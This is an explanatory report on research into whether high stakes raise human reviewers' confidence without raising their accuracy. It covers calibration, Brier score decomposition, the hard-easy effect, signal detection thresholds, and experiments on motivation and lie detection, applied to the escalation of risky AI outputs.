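# Do high stakes make human reviewers more confident and less accurate?

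## What stakes, confidence and accuracy mean, and how they are compared

Organisations that use AI systems often keep a person in charge of the cases that matter most. An automatic filter or a junior employee flags a worrying AI output, such as chemistry instructions that might help someone make a poison or a command that would delete a customer's records. The output is labelled "high risk" and sent to a human reviewer, who decides whether it is correct, safe or acceptable. Passing a case from a routine check to a person, or from one person to a more senior one, is called *escalation*. Much of its appeal comes from the common-sense assumption that reviewers who know a case is serious will take more care and so be right more often.

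Knowing that a case is serious could instead make the reviewer more confident in a verdict that is no more accurate, or even less accurate. Psychologists have studied parts of this question since the 1970s, mostly without AI in mind.

In research on judgment, a *judge* is anyone who makes the judgment under study, such as a student taking a quiz or a physician reading a scan. *Stakes* are how much depends on the judgment, for the judge or for other people. *Difficulty* is how often competent judges get a case wrong, regardless of the stakes. Telling two brown mushrooms apart from a photograph is equally hard whether the judge is answering a quiz or deciding which one to eat. Checking that a drug dose has its decimal point in the right place is easy, although a life may depend on it.

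*Accuracy* is the share of judgments that are correct. *Confidence* is how likely a judge thinks she is to be right, given as a probability or a rating on a scale. *Calibration* is how well the two match. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right on about 80% of the answers she was 80% sure of. Average confidence minus accuracy is called *overconfidence* when it is positive and *underconfidence* when it is negative. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle writes this difference as OC = f − d, where f is average confidence over a set of questions and d is the proportion correct.

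In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly believing oneself better than others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The subtraction above comes closest to measuring overestimation. They report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance but also wrongly believe they did worse than others. So a reviewer who says her colleagues are better at hard cases may still be overconfident about her own verdicts.

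### Three claims in one

The claim that high stakes make reviewers more confident and less accurate has three parts, and each needs its own evidence. When more depends on a judgment, confidence has to rise, accuracy has to fall or at least not rise, and both have to happen in the same people on comparable cases.

Confidence and accuracy should be compared in the same judges, because group averages can mislead. Suppose a high-risk label makes half of a team ten points more confident and ten points more accurate, while the other half keep their old confidence and become ten points less accurate. The team's average confidence rises by five points and its average accuracy stays the same. This could be mistaken for the effect, even though everyone who became more confident also became more accurate. Combining a study of students' confidence with a study of physicians' accuracy is riskier still.

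"Fail to rise" needs care too, because a small study can easily miss a real rise in accuracy. With accuracy near 0.80 and 100 independent judgments at each level of stakes, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. A researcher who found no change in such a study could not rule out that high stakes had made people considerably more accurate.

Accuracy can also fall when a reviewer responds sensibly to high stakes. Every reviewer has a *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence she requires before she calls an output dangerous, and it is sensible to lower it when missing a danger would do great harm. Suppose that, in a batch of 100 outputs, she now blocks two more that are dangerous and ten more that are harmless. Her accuracy has dropped by eight percentage points, but she may well have done the right thing. A more useful measure here is *discrimination*,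 which is how well her judgments separate dangerous outputs from harmless ones, regardless of her threshold and apart from calibration.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is a common way to measure calibration and discrimination together. Let a reviewer give every output a probability of being dangerous. The score is the average squared distance between those probabilities and the truth, so that zero is perfect:

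B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of outputs, fᵢ is the probability she gave to output i, and oᵢ is 1 if that output really was dangerous and 0 if it was not. The sign Σ means "add up over all the outputs". Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, a study of Canadian intelligence analysts, use a standard split of the score into three parts:

B = VI − DI + CI

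To compute the parts, sort the outputs into K groups, so that all the outputs in a group received the same probability. Group k contains Nₖ outputs with probability fₖ, and a share ōₖ of them turned out to be dangerous. The share of dangerous outputs in the whole set is ō, the *base rate*. Then, with the sums running over the K groups:

VI = ō(1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

CI = (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

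VI is the variance of the outcomes. Merkle and Hartman (2018) explain in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that this is the score someone would get by giving every case the base rate. Here it reflects the mix of cases, not the reviewer's skill. DI measures discrimination, and larger values are better. CI is called calibration, but smaller values are better, which is confusing, so Merkle and Hartman suggest "miscalibration" as a more useful name.

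If 20 of 100 outputs are dangerous, VI is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Ana gives every output a probability of 0.20. She is perfectly calibrated, so her CI is zero, but she doesn't separate dangerous outputs from safe ones, so her DI is also zero and her score is 0.16. Ben gives 0.80 to twenty outputs, of which sixteen are dangerous, and 0.05 to the other eighty, of which four are. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his DI is 0.09, so his score is 0.07. Carla sorts the outputs into the same two groups as Ben but is certain about each, giving the first a probability of 1 and the second 0. Her DI is still 0.09, but her CI is 0.01, so her score is 0.08. Carla is overconfident, but she is still a much better reviewer than Ana because she separates most of the dangerous outputs from the safe ones.

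Real values can be similar to Ben's. Mandel and Barnes found a score of 0.074 across 1,514 forecasts, which is a VI of 0.240 minus a DI of 0.182 plus a CI of 0.016.

A difference in base rates can distort a comparison between high and low stakes. If dangerous outputs make up 20% of routine cases and 50% of escalated ones, VI rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the Brier score can get worse even though the reviewer's skill has not changed. Researchers therefore look at the score's components separately or divide DI by VI, as Mandel and Barnes did when they found that analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes. CI squares the errors, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and researchers still need to subtract accuracy from confidence. Merkle and Hartman also point out that the decomposition suits repeated judgments about one kind of event, such as whether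 it will rain. It is poorly suited to a review queue that mixes bomb recipes with bad tax advice.

### Stakes or difficulty?

Suppose an organisation's reviewers had a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.85 on routine cases, but a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.60 on escalated cases. They were 5 points underconfident on routine cases and 25 points overconfident on escalated ones. One can also apply the Brier score by treating each verdict as a forecast of its own correctness. If every verdict carried the mean confidence for its set, the score would worsen from 0.13 on routine cases to about 0.30 on escalated ones. About two thirds of that increase comes from VI, which in this use depends on how often the reviewers were right, and the rest comes from worse calibration.

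These invented figures can't establish that high stakes made the reviewers overconfident, though figures like them would convince many people. Somebody chose which cases to escalate, and what makes a case alarming often makes it hard as well. The records fit equally well whether escalated cases are harder and the label has no effect, or both kinds of case are equally hard and the label causes all the overconfidence.

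| Kind of case, and label the reviewer sees | If only the cases matter (confidence / accuracy) | If only the label matters (confidence / accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine case, routine label | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Escalated case, high-risk label | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.60 |
| Escalated case, routine label | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Routine case, high-risk label | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.60 |

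The organisation's records cover only the top two rows, where the accounts agree. Filling in the other rows requires an experiment that gives the same cases to different reviewers, chosen at random to see them with or without the high-risk label. Because both groups review equally difficult cases, any lasting difference in confidence or accuracy comes from the label. The true answer could be a mixture of these accounts.

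When researchers cannot assign stakes at random, they can still record stakes and difficulty separately. Mandel and Barnes had experts code each forecast as easier or harder and as more or less important for policy. The two codes were only weakly correlated (0.17), so the researchers could estimate the contribution of each while holding the other constant. Both contributed to underconfidence, which was greater on harder forecasts and on important ones. The study covered only fifteen analysts in one government office, and a coder's rating of importance is weaker evidence than random assignment. But these were real forecasts, and the analysts were not overconfident on the important ones.

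### The hard-easy effect

Difficulty is the obvious rival explanation because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. Studies of it might ask people which of two countries has the larger population and how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where fewer than about 75% of answers were right, and underconfident on easier sets. Researchers have found the same pattern many times since. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asked 200 Americans which of two large US cities had more people. On the hard questions, their average confidence was 75.1% but they got 45.2% right, which is worse than chance. On the easy questions, their average confidence was 84.7% and they got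 92.1% right. Accuracy was about 47 points lower on the hard questions, but confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that psychologists had read far too much into this pattern. Part of their case is that people who write quizzes like surprising facts, which mislead people who reason sensibly from cues that usually work. They compared 95 sets of questions that researchers had chosen informally in this way with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both. Accuracy was 0.64 on the informal sets and 0.72 on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine percentage points on the informal sets and one point on the random ones.

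Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had already countered this argument by saying that random sets are just easier. To address this, Juslin and colleagues picked hard sets of both kinds with the same accuracy, 0.65. Overconfidence was still 10 points on the informal sets and 5 on the random ones, so how questions are chosen matters even at equal difficulty.

The rest of their argument is statistical. On a scale from 50% to 100%, an error at the top can only lower a confidence rating and an error at the bottom can only raise it, and this alone produces some underconfidence on easy sets and overconfidence on hard ones. Plotting overconfidence against accuracy is also a problem, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose a judge's long-run confidence and accuracy are both 75% on every set, but by luck she gets 70% right on one set and 80% on another. She will look five points overconfident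 on the "hard" set and five points underconfident on the "easy" one, even though neither she nor the difficulty of the questions changed.

Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 random sets from their own laboratory. To deal with luck, they used half of each set to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by about six points for each ten-point drop in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by two, a trend too small to distinguish from zero. They warn that each correction relies on its own assumptions and that errors can accumulate when both are applied.

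Merkle turned the luck argument into a short proof. Across sets of questions, the covariance of accuracy with overconfidence is

cov(d, OC) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

and the hard-easy effect is just the case where this is negative. That is bound to happen whenever accuracy varies more from set to set than confidence does, and on any realistic test it does, because each answer scores 1 or 0 while confidence moves over a narrower range. A judge who knows her exact chance of being right on every single question will show the effect. So will a student who clicks through the experiment without reading it. Dorst makes a related point with a simulation of an ideally rational judge: on the tests where she happened to get only 60% right, her average confidence was still 72.7%. Dorst's human participants strayed further from calibration than this ideal judge did, though by less than a comparison with perfect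 calibration would suggest.

On this evidence, I think we can't infer a flaw in the judge's thinking from overconfidence on hard cases, let alone an effect of stakes.

On hard sets, people's stated confidence still exceeds their accuracy, so an organisation that acts on a reviewer's "85% sure" will be wrong more often than it expects, whether or not psychologists would call the gap a bias. The selection of questions also matters more for escalation than for quizzes. A filter may pick out odd and borderline outputs much as a quiz writer might pick trick questions, so reviewers could be overconfident on escalated cases even if the label had no influence on them.

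In the invented example, mean confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.85 on the escalated cases. This is not the usual pattern, since confidence fell on Dorst's hard questions and stayed level between the two kinds of set that Juslin and colleagues compared. The cases themselves might still explain the rise, if many of the escalated outputs looked blatantly dangerous but were harmless.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

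Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of stakes. In some, researchers tell participants that a judgment is important, and in others they pay for correct answers. Because participants are assigned to treatments at random, a difference in confidence or accuracy can be attributed to the stakes. But a stern instruction or a few dollars matters little compared with a decision about a dangerous output, and payment raises the stakes only for the person making the judgment. There may also be a ceiling effect, because people who are already 95% sure have little room to become more confident.

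In some studies, doctors, police and security officials judge test cases with known right answers. If the researchers vary the difficulty but not the stakes, the results can show how well calibrated these professionals are on hard cases, but not how stakes affect them. Other studies score real judgments against outcomes. Those judgments have real consequences, but the stakes aren't randomly assigned, so separating the effect of stakes from that of difficulty depends largely on whether anyone measured difficulty.

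Inquiries into notorious errors can show that confident experts were wrong, and sometimes how they went wrong, but not how often this happens, because no one holds an inquiry into a confident judgment that turned out to be right. Studies of people who label and grade AI outputs examine the same work this report is about, although a single grade rarely has the consequences of an escalated case. Trials of training, independent second reviews and known-answer cases address how to get more correct verdicts from the people who receive the hard cases, a practical problem that remains even if stakes have no effect on confidence.

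## Theories of why stakes might raise or lower confidence

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate even when little is at stake. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews research in which this happened with clouds of dots, striped patterns and similar material. In one experiment, researchers gave participants false feedback during training, telling some that they were doing better than other people and others that they were doing worse. The feedback changed participants' confidence in the later test but not their accuracy. In other experiments, an easy trial left people more confident on the next one, even when it was a different task. A reviewer who reaches an escalated case after a run of easy ones might carry over some unearned confidence in the same way. Rahnev concludes that several mechanisms can separate confidence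 from accuracy, but that such separations are rare and often moderate in size.

High stakes could trigger some mechanisms of this kind but not others. Most of the theories below were not developed to explain the effects of stakes, so they need an added assumption about how knowing that a case is serious changes what the person judging it wants or does. That assumption is usually the least tested part of the explanation.

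### Protecting a view of oneself as competent

A reviewer who thinks she is good at her job may find it unpleasant to admit that she doesn't know whether an answer is right. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding clashing beliefs *cognitive dissonance*. Blanton, Pelham and colleagues (2001) argued in *Overconfidence as Dissonance Reduction* that people relieve this discomfort by becoming surer of their answers, especially when a mistake would threaten a self-image they value.

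Their first study was a blind taste test of Coke and Pepsi with 141 students. Students with a stronger preference for one cola were no better at telling the two apart, but they were more confident that they had. Confidence was about two percentage points higher for each point of preference on a scale from 0 to 8. This link disappeared among students who, before tasting, had written about a part of their lives that made them proud, perhaps because being reminded of their strengths made doubt about the colas easier to bear.

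In the second study, 194 students at the end of a real exam rated how likely they were to have answered each of four exam questions correctly. About half gave the highest possible rating to the importance of doing well in the course. On the fourth question, which only 36% of the class had answered correctly, these students' average confidence was 69.5%, compared with 61.5% for everyone else, after adjusting for accuracy. Just before that question, the researchers had reminded some students that the lowest exam score would not count. Among students who did not get the reminder, those who cared most were 15 points more confident than the others (74.7% compared with 59.8%), while the gap was one point among those who did.

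This pattern is consistent with an effect of stakes on confidence but doesn't establish one, because the students rated importance themselves, and those who care most about a course may differ from their classmates in other ways. The reminder is better evidence because it amounts to lowering the stakes and the researchers controlled who saw it. But only the most invested students were less confident with the reminder than without it. The rest were slightly more confident, and across the whole class the reminder made no detectable difference. The students saw it after they had finished answering, so it could not have affected their accuracy.

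Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, doubt that self-image matters this much. In their experiments, the wish to see oneself favourably inflated people's self-assessments mainly when the trait was vague, and the bias shrank or disappeared once the researchers defined the trait or the standard more clearly. Task difficulty affected self-assessments more consistently than motivation did. These experiments concerned how people rank themselves against others, whereas Blanton and colleagues asked how sure students were of particular answers, so both sets of results could be right. Still, the experiments give a reason to expect self-image to matter less when reviewers work to a precise definition of a dangerous output than when they rely on a general sense of what seems harmful.

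If high stakes raise confidence through self-protection, the effect should depend on how much a reviewer's self-image rests on the verdict, and only indirectly on how many people an error might hurt. A "high risk" label should raise confidence much more in a specialist who prides herself on spotting dangerous chemistry than in a colleague covering her shift. Accuracy should not change unless the specialist feels so sure that she stops checking early.

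### Reading evidence in favour of the leading answer

People who judge evidence piece by piece usually lean one way before they have seen all of it. *Information distortion* is the tendency to read each new piece as more favourable to the leading option than it is. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, tracked this distortion in entrepreneurs deciding whether to take on a business venture, such as a laundry additive that releases trapped sweat from synthetic fabrics. After an introduction, the entrepreneurs read four more pages, on distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had written and pretested each of these pages to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the venture.

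After each page, the entrepreneurs rated how attractive that page alone made the venture, from 1 to 9, and then estimated the chance that they would commit to it. Since the pages were neutral, an unbiased reader should have answered 5. A 7 therefore counted as two points of distortion, in favour of the leading option if the person was leaning towards the venture, and against the leading option if they were leaning towards rejecting it. Boyle and colleagues found that the more confident people were in the leading option, the more they read the next page in its favour, and that this reading made them more confident still. This happened whether they were leaning towards yes or no.

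Reviewers who read neutral evidence as support for what they already believe can become much more confident without good reason. Suppose a reviewer starts out 60% sure that an output is dangerous, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She then reads four neutral pieces of evidence and treats each as favouring "dangerous" by 1.3 to 1. Her odds rise to 1.5 × 1.3⁴, or about 4.3 to 1, so she is now 81% sure. A colleague who starts out 60% sure that the output is harmless, and treats each of the same four pieces as favouring "harmless" by 1.3 to 1, ends up 81% sure that it is harmless.

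Experts distort evidence too. On a scale where 100% is the most distortion possible, Boyle and colleagues report averages from earlier research of about 15% for physicians and for auditors, and 31% for mock jurors. People's own reports of whether they were biased were unrelated to how much they had distorted the evidence. In earlier experiments by Russo and others, urging people to work harder did not reduce distortion. This matters because organisations hope that telling reviewers a case is serious will make them work harder.

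The entrepreneurs' study did not compare high stakes with low ones, so the link to stakes is an inference. A "high risk" label may give reviewers an initial leaning by making them suspect danger before they read the file. Serious cases also tend to arrive with more material, so the cycle repeats more times. Confidence should then rise with each item, while accuracy depends on whether the initial leaning was right. Reviewers who side with the filter that escalates cases will mostly be correct if the filter is usually correct, but they will confidently confirm its mistakes if most of its alarms are false.

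### Taking more evidence as a sign of being right

The best-known study of how extra information affects confidence was done by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp in 1965. Scott Plous describes it in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Eight clinical psychologists, eighteen graduate students and six undergraduates read the case of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran, in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their average confidence rose from 33% after the first instalment to 53% after the last, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%.

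Gill, Swann and Silvera (1998), in *On the Genesis of Confidence*, offer a reason why extra information could make people more confident without making them more accurate. They propose that a detailed and coherent impression makes judgments come easily, and that people mistake this ease for a sign that they are right. They showed students a videotaped interview with a stranger and asked them to judge the stranger's sexual history, intelligence and social skills, among other things. Some students heard only about the person's studies, plans and home town. Others also heard the person respond to 15 statements about attitudes and behaviour. In one pair of groups, average confidence was 51% with the shorter soundtrack and 70% with the longer one, but accuracy was no different.

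In the main part of that experiment, the most confident students had heard more and had known in advance which traits they would be judging. Many escalated cases similarly come with a thick file and a named risk. Just thinking about the name of a trait may be enough to raise confidence. In another experiment, students who had spent five minutes writing a definition of "ambition" were later more confident about a stranger's ambition than about his intelligence, and students who had defined "intelligence" showed the reverse.

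Gill and colleagues also tested what kind of information has this effect. Students rated a woman called Lisa, read six facts about her, and rated her again. Learning that she lived within walking distance of campus did not raise their confidence. Learning that she enjoyed old films and mysteries made them more confident about how kind and intelligent she was, although independent raters had found that such facts did not indicate either trait or its absence. A reviewer may likewise gain unwarranted confidence from user history and conversation logs that seem relevant but have no bearing on whether the output is dangerous.

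Extra material can be useful, in which case accuracy should rise along with confidence. In one of the experiments, richer information went with larger errors about sexual history but smaller errors about self-image. Ease made these students confident, but a serious case may feel harder because the reviewer questions every step. Her confidence should fall if she takes the struggle as a sign that she might be wrong, and rise if she takes it as a sign of thoroughness. Neither Oskamp nor Gill and colleagues separated effort from the amount of information, so their results don't show which is more likely.

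### Stated confidence and private belief

All the theories so far concern what a judge believes, but a reviewer may also say "95% sure" because her manager is listening. Plous raises this problem when discussing NASA's official estimate of the risk of a space shuttle accident, which implied about one accident in 300 years of daily launches. The agency's managers may have believed that figure, or they may have needed to look as if they did.

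*Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)* (Alex Van Zant, 2022) compared people who advised others with people who made judgments in private. The advisers expressed more confidence than their private beliefs supported when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent was in their interest. High stakes often bring both conditions, since senior people read the verdicts on serious cases and remember which reviewers sounded confident.

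The Brier score penalizes exaggeration. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 70% chance that an output is dangerous. If she states 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she states 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. Her expected score is best when she states the probability she believes. When researchers pay people according to this score, people therefore do best by reporting their true beliefs, provided they care more about the payment than about how they look.

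Blanton and colleagues considered whether their students were exaggerating their confidence to look sure of themselves. They thought this unlikely, since someone who knew the right answers could show that a student was overconfident. They conceded, though, that the students might have cared more about looking sure at the time than about looking foolish later.

If reviewers exaggerate for an audience, their stated confidence should rise with the stakes while their private confidence and accuracy stay the same, and the gap between stated and private confidence should disappear when they answer anonymously. People who act on an exaggerated claim of 95% confidence are harmed just as much as if the reviewer had believed it, but the remedy is different because she already knows she is less sure than that.

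### Fear of being wrong and the wish for a quick answer

High stakes could also plausibly lower confidence, because people who dread a mistake tend to doubt themselves. Mayseless and Kruglanski (1987), in *What makes you so sure?*, studied this fear alongside an opposing motive, the wish to settle on a clear answer. In two experiments, they measured people's initial confidence in a hypothesis and how much each new piece of information changed it. People with a strong fear of being wrong started out less confident, and new information changed their confidence less. People with a strong wish for a clear answer showed the opposite pattern. In a third experiment, on recognising objects, fear of being wrong led people to think of more possible answers, and the wish for a clear answer led them to think of fewer.

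These motives also affect whose opinions people seek. In the four experiments in *Motivational Effects in the Social Comparison of Opinions*, people who feared being wrong were more inclined to compare their views with people who disagreed, while people who wanted a clear answer preferred those who agreed. A reviewer who fears being wrong might therefore seek out a colleague who disagrees, although people sometimes conform to the group on hard and important tasks.

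The Canadian intelligence analysts were more underconfident on important forecasts, which fits fear of error better than any theory in which stakes make people surer. Fear of error would also explain why, in experiments with money, the prospect of losing it has tended to lower confidence and the prospect of gaining it to raise confidence. The effect of fear on accuracy is less clear. Thinking of more possibilities helps a reviewer whose first reading of an output was wrong if she has the evidence to choose among them, but without that evidence it only makes her less sure.

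Many escalated cases are urgent as well as serious. If an AI agent is about to delete a customer's records and a reviewer has one minute to decide whether to stop it, she has reason both to fear a mistake and to want a quick answer. Mayseless and Kruglanski's results give no single prediction for her. If an experiment raises the stakes and shortens the deadline together, researchers can't tell which motive caused any effect they find.

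### A lower threshold for calling something dangerous

*Signal detection theory*, a standard model of yes-or-no judgments, shows how much accuracy a reviewer can lose just by lowering her decision threshold. Suppose each output gives her an impression of danger that can be expressed as a number. The impressions from harmless outputs form a bell curve centred on −0.5, and those from dangerous outputs form one centred on +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures how well she can tell dangerous outputs from harmless ones. Here d′ = 1. The curves overlap a good deal, so she will make mistakes wherever she sets her threshold.

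She calls an output dangerous when her impression of it exceeds her decision threshold. With a neutral threshold of 0, halfway between the centres, she catches 69% of the dangerous outputs (hits) and wrongly blocks 31% of the harmless ones (false alarms). If an alarming label makes her lower the threshold to −0.5, she catches 84% of the dangerous outputs and blocks 50% of the harmless ones. If 10% of all outputs are dangerous, her accuracy drops from 69% to 53%. The table gives the figures for 1,000 outputs, and its top row adds the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

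| Threshold | Dangerous: caught / missed | Harmless: blocked / passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (2.2) | 4 / 96 | 3 / 897 | 90% |
| Neutral (0) | 69 / 31 | 278 / 622 | 69% |
| Alarmed (−0.5) | 84 / 16 | 450 / 450 | 53% |

The reviewer's discrimination is the same in every row. In the most accurate row, she is close to useless because she misses 96 of the 100 dangerous outputs. Moving from the neutral to the alarmed threshold makes her catch 15 more dangerous outputs and block 172 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous output does more than about 11.5 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, as it obviously does when the dangerous outputs are instructions for making a nerve agent.

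Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, give the formula for the best threshold. Measured from the neutral point, and adapted to this example, it is

k = (1/d′) × ln[(P(harmless) / P(dangerous)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

where P is the share of outputs of each kind and ln is the natural logarithm. With equal costs, k = ln 9, or about 2.2, which is the most accurate threshold in the table. The neutral threshold is best when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and the alarmed one when it costs about fifteen times as much.

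The consequences of a mistake should affect a reviewer's decision but not her confidence. Locke and colleagues illustrate this with a radiologist looking for a tumour. If the patient smokes, cancer is more likely, so the radiologist should be readier to diagnose it and more confident in the diagnosis. If the cancer would be deadly, she should also be readier to diagnose it, sometimes even when she thinks it probably isn't there. But she should be no more confident, because the deadliness of a tumour is not evidence that it is there.

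The reviewer in the example is in that position most of the time. At the alarmed threshold, only 16% of the outputs she blocks are dangerous, down from 20% at the neutral threshold. If she were well calibrated, her average confidence across all her verdicts would fall with her accuracy, from 69% to 53%. If her confidence stayed at 69%, a researcher would record 16 points of overconfidence, even though the reviewer had lost no skill.

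Locke and colleagues had participants judge whether striped patterns tilted left or right, and varied how common each tilt was and how many points each correct answer earned. No participant's confidence followed the ideal pattern. Some rated their confidence as if neither the base rate nor the points mattered. The others shifted their confidence along with their decisions, so that an answer worth more points also felt more certain.

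When stakes are high, a reviewer of the second sort could become more confident and less accurate about the outputs she blocks, because she confuses how bad a mistake would be with how likely it is. Suppose she calls herself "highly confident" whenever her impression is at least one standard deviation beyond her threshold. She is then highly confident in 26% of her "dangerous" verdicts at the neutral threshold and 36% at the alarmed threshold, even though a smaller share of those verdicts are right at the alarmed threshold. Across all her verdicts, though, the share she is highly confident in would fall slightly, from 38% to 34%, because she would be more hesitant about passing anything. Researchers who report only her average confidence would therefore miss the increase among her "dangerous" verdicts.

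People usually shift their thresholds less than the formula recommends, and Locke and colleagues note that most studies find a bigger shortfall when rewards change than when base rates change. A likely reason, according to *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), is that people care about being right even when they would earn more by being right less often. Real reviewers may therefore respond less strongly to a frightening label than the reviewer in this example.

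### Predictions to test

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once and cancel each other out, so finding no change in average confidence does not rule them all out. The last column of the table gives, for each mechanism, a result that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Mechanism | Confidence as stakes rise | Accuracy as stakes rise | Telling result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting self-image | Up, mostly in judges who value their skill | Flat | The rise shrinks when a mistake is less of a threat to the judge |
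| Reading evidence for the leading answer | Up with each new item | Up or down, depending on the first lean | The same evidence in another order leads to another verdict |
| Taking more evidence as a sign of being right | Up | Flat, unless the extra evidence is informative | Uninformative detail raises confidence even at equal stakes |
| Showing certainty to an audience | Stated confidence up, private belief unchanged | Flat | The rise disappears in anonymous answers |
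| Fear of being wrong | Down | Flat or up | Judges consider more possible answers |
| Wish for a quick answer | Up | Flat or down | Judges consider fewer possible answers |
| Lower threshold for "dangerous" | Down if calibrated; up for "dangerous" verdicts if costs leak into confidence | Down when most cases are harmless | More hits and more false alarms, with d′ unchanged |

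## Experiments that made a judgment seem more important

The most direct way to test these predictions is to give everyone the same cases and tell only some people that a lot depends on their answers. Researchers have done this with exam questions, videotaped liars, police lineups and imaginary diseases. In a few experiments, people became more confident and less accurate, but in others the stakes made little difference or people's answers improved.

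### An exam and twelve speakers

In 1974 the psychologist Joan Sieber told half of a group of 40 students that a midterm exam was their last chance. These students expressed less uncertainty than the others and judged their own knowledge less accurately. Their calibration was therefore worse, which can happen even when students answer just as many questions correctly. The result fits a later finding by Blanton and colleagues that the most invested exam-takers were less confident after a reminder that their lowest score would not count. But with only about 20 students in each half, a few unusually overconfident people could have produced much of the difference in Sieber's study.

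Porter, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *Genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration … or is it?*, found that people who were more motivated to catch liars were more confident but less accurate. They showed 151 people videos of 12 speakers who were either lying or telling the truth about a personal experience. Dalhousie University, where Porter had his laboratory, reported in *Detecting deception* (2007) that the participants were undergraduates and that half of the stories were made up. To motivate some of the participants, the researchers offered them money and told them that only a few people are particularly good at catching liars. These participants got 46% of their judgments right, compared with 60% for the less motivated group.

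Porter and colleagues report that highly motivated participants had a relatively low hit rate and a high false-alarm rate. A hit is a lie that the participant calls a lie, and a false alarm is a true story that she calls a lie. A change in how readily participants called people liars can't explain this result, because it would move both rates in the same direction.

The overall scores lead to the same conclusion. With equal numbers of lies and true stories, accuracy is

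A = ½ + (H − F)/2

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. A participant who catches 60% of the lies and doubts 40% of the true stories scores 60%. Suppose she becomes much more suspicious but is just as good at telling lies from truth. Under the bell-curve model of the previous section, she might now catch 75% of the lies and doubt 57% of the true stories, which gives her a score of 59%. Even if she called all twelve speakers liars, she would score 50%. Lowering the threshold was much more costly for the reviewer in the previous section because nine in ten of her cases were harmless. In Porter's experiment it could not have taken accuracy from 60% to 46%, so the motivated participants seem to have become worse at discrimination.

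A score below 50% suggests bad luck or a misleading cue. For example, people often take fidgeting as a sign of lying, so if several of the honest speakers happened to fidget, the participants who watched most closely for it would have made the most mistakes. The difference between the groups is too large to be explained by which students ended up in which group. With about 75 people in each group and 12 judgments per person, the margin of error on the difference is roughly five percentage points. But everyone watched the same 12 speakers, and a different 12 might have produced a different result.

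Porter and colleagues also gave some participants accurate feedback on their judgments, others inaccurate feedback and the rest none. Both kinds of feedback reduced the harm done by high motivation, but probably did not remove it. If feedback had closed the gap between the high- and low-motivation groups completely, and the feedback groups were of equal size, the gap among people without feedback would have had to be about 42 points for the average to be 14. Michael Woodworth, one of the researchers, suggested an explanation for the odd finding that even inaccurate feedback helped. He said in the university's account that any feedback made people reflect on their decisions. Each combination of motivation and feedback had only about 25 people, though, so the comparison between accurate and inaccurate feedback is weak.

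Porter and colleagues attributed the whole pattern to tunnel vision, in which someone eager to catch a lie settles on a verdict early and stops considering the alternative. *The truth about lies* (Porter and ten Brinke, 2010) repeated this explanation three years later and called lower accuracy with higher confidence a dangerous combination. Tunnel vision resembles the information distortion that Boyle and colleagues measured page by page, but Porter and colleagues inferred tunnel vision from the final verdicts.

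### Trying harder to read other people

An earlier experiment had found a similar loss of accuracy. In *Detecting Deception and Judge's Involvement*, Forrest and Feldman (2000) got some of their 66 participants highly involved in the task, then showed all of them videos of honest and dishonest statements. The less involved participants were better at detecting deception. Forrest and Feldman had predicted this, reasoning that involved people concentrate on what a speaker says, while the most useful signs of lying are in how the speaker behaves.

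If they are right, motivation should do less harm when people can only listen. In *Motivation Enhances the Ability to Detect Truth from Deception in Audio-only Messages* (2014), 81 people, some of whom had the prospect of a monetary reward, judged ten recorded statements about a travel experience. The motivated participants were more accurate overall. They recognised more of the true statements but were no better at recognising the lies. If they had only become more willing to believe people, they should also have missed more lies, so this looks more like a modest gain in telling truths from lies, although each person judged only ten statements. The abstract gives no result for confidence, so the experiment bears only on the claim about accuracy.

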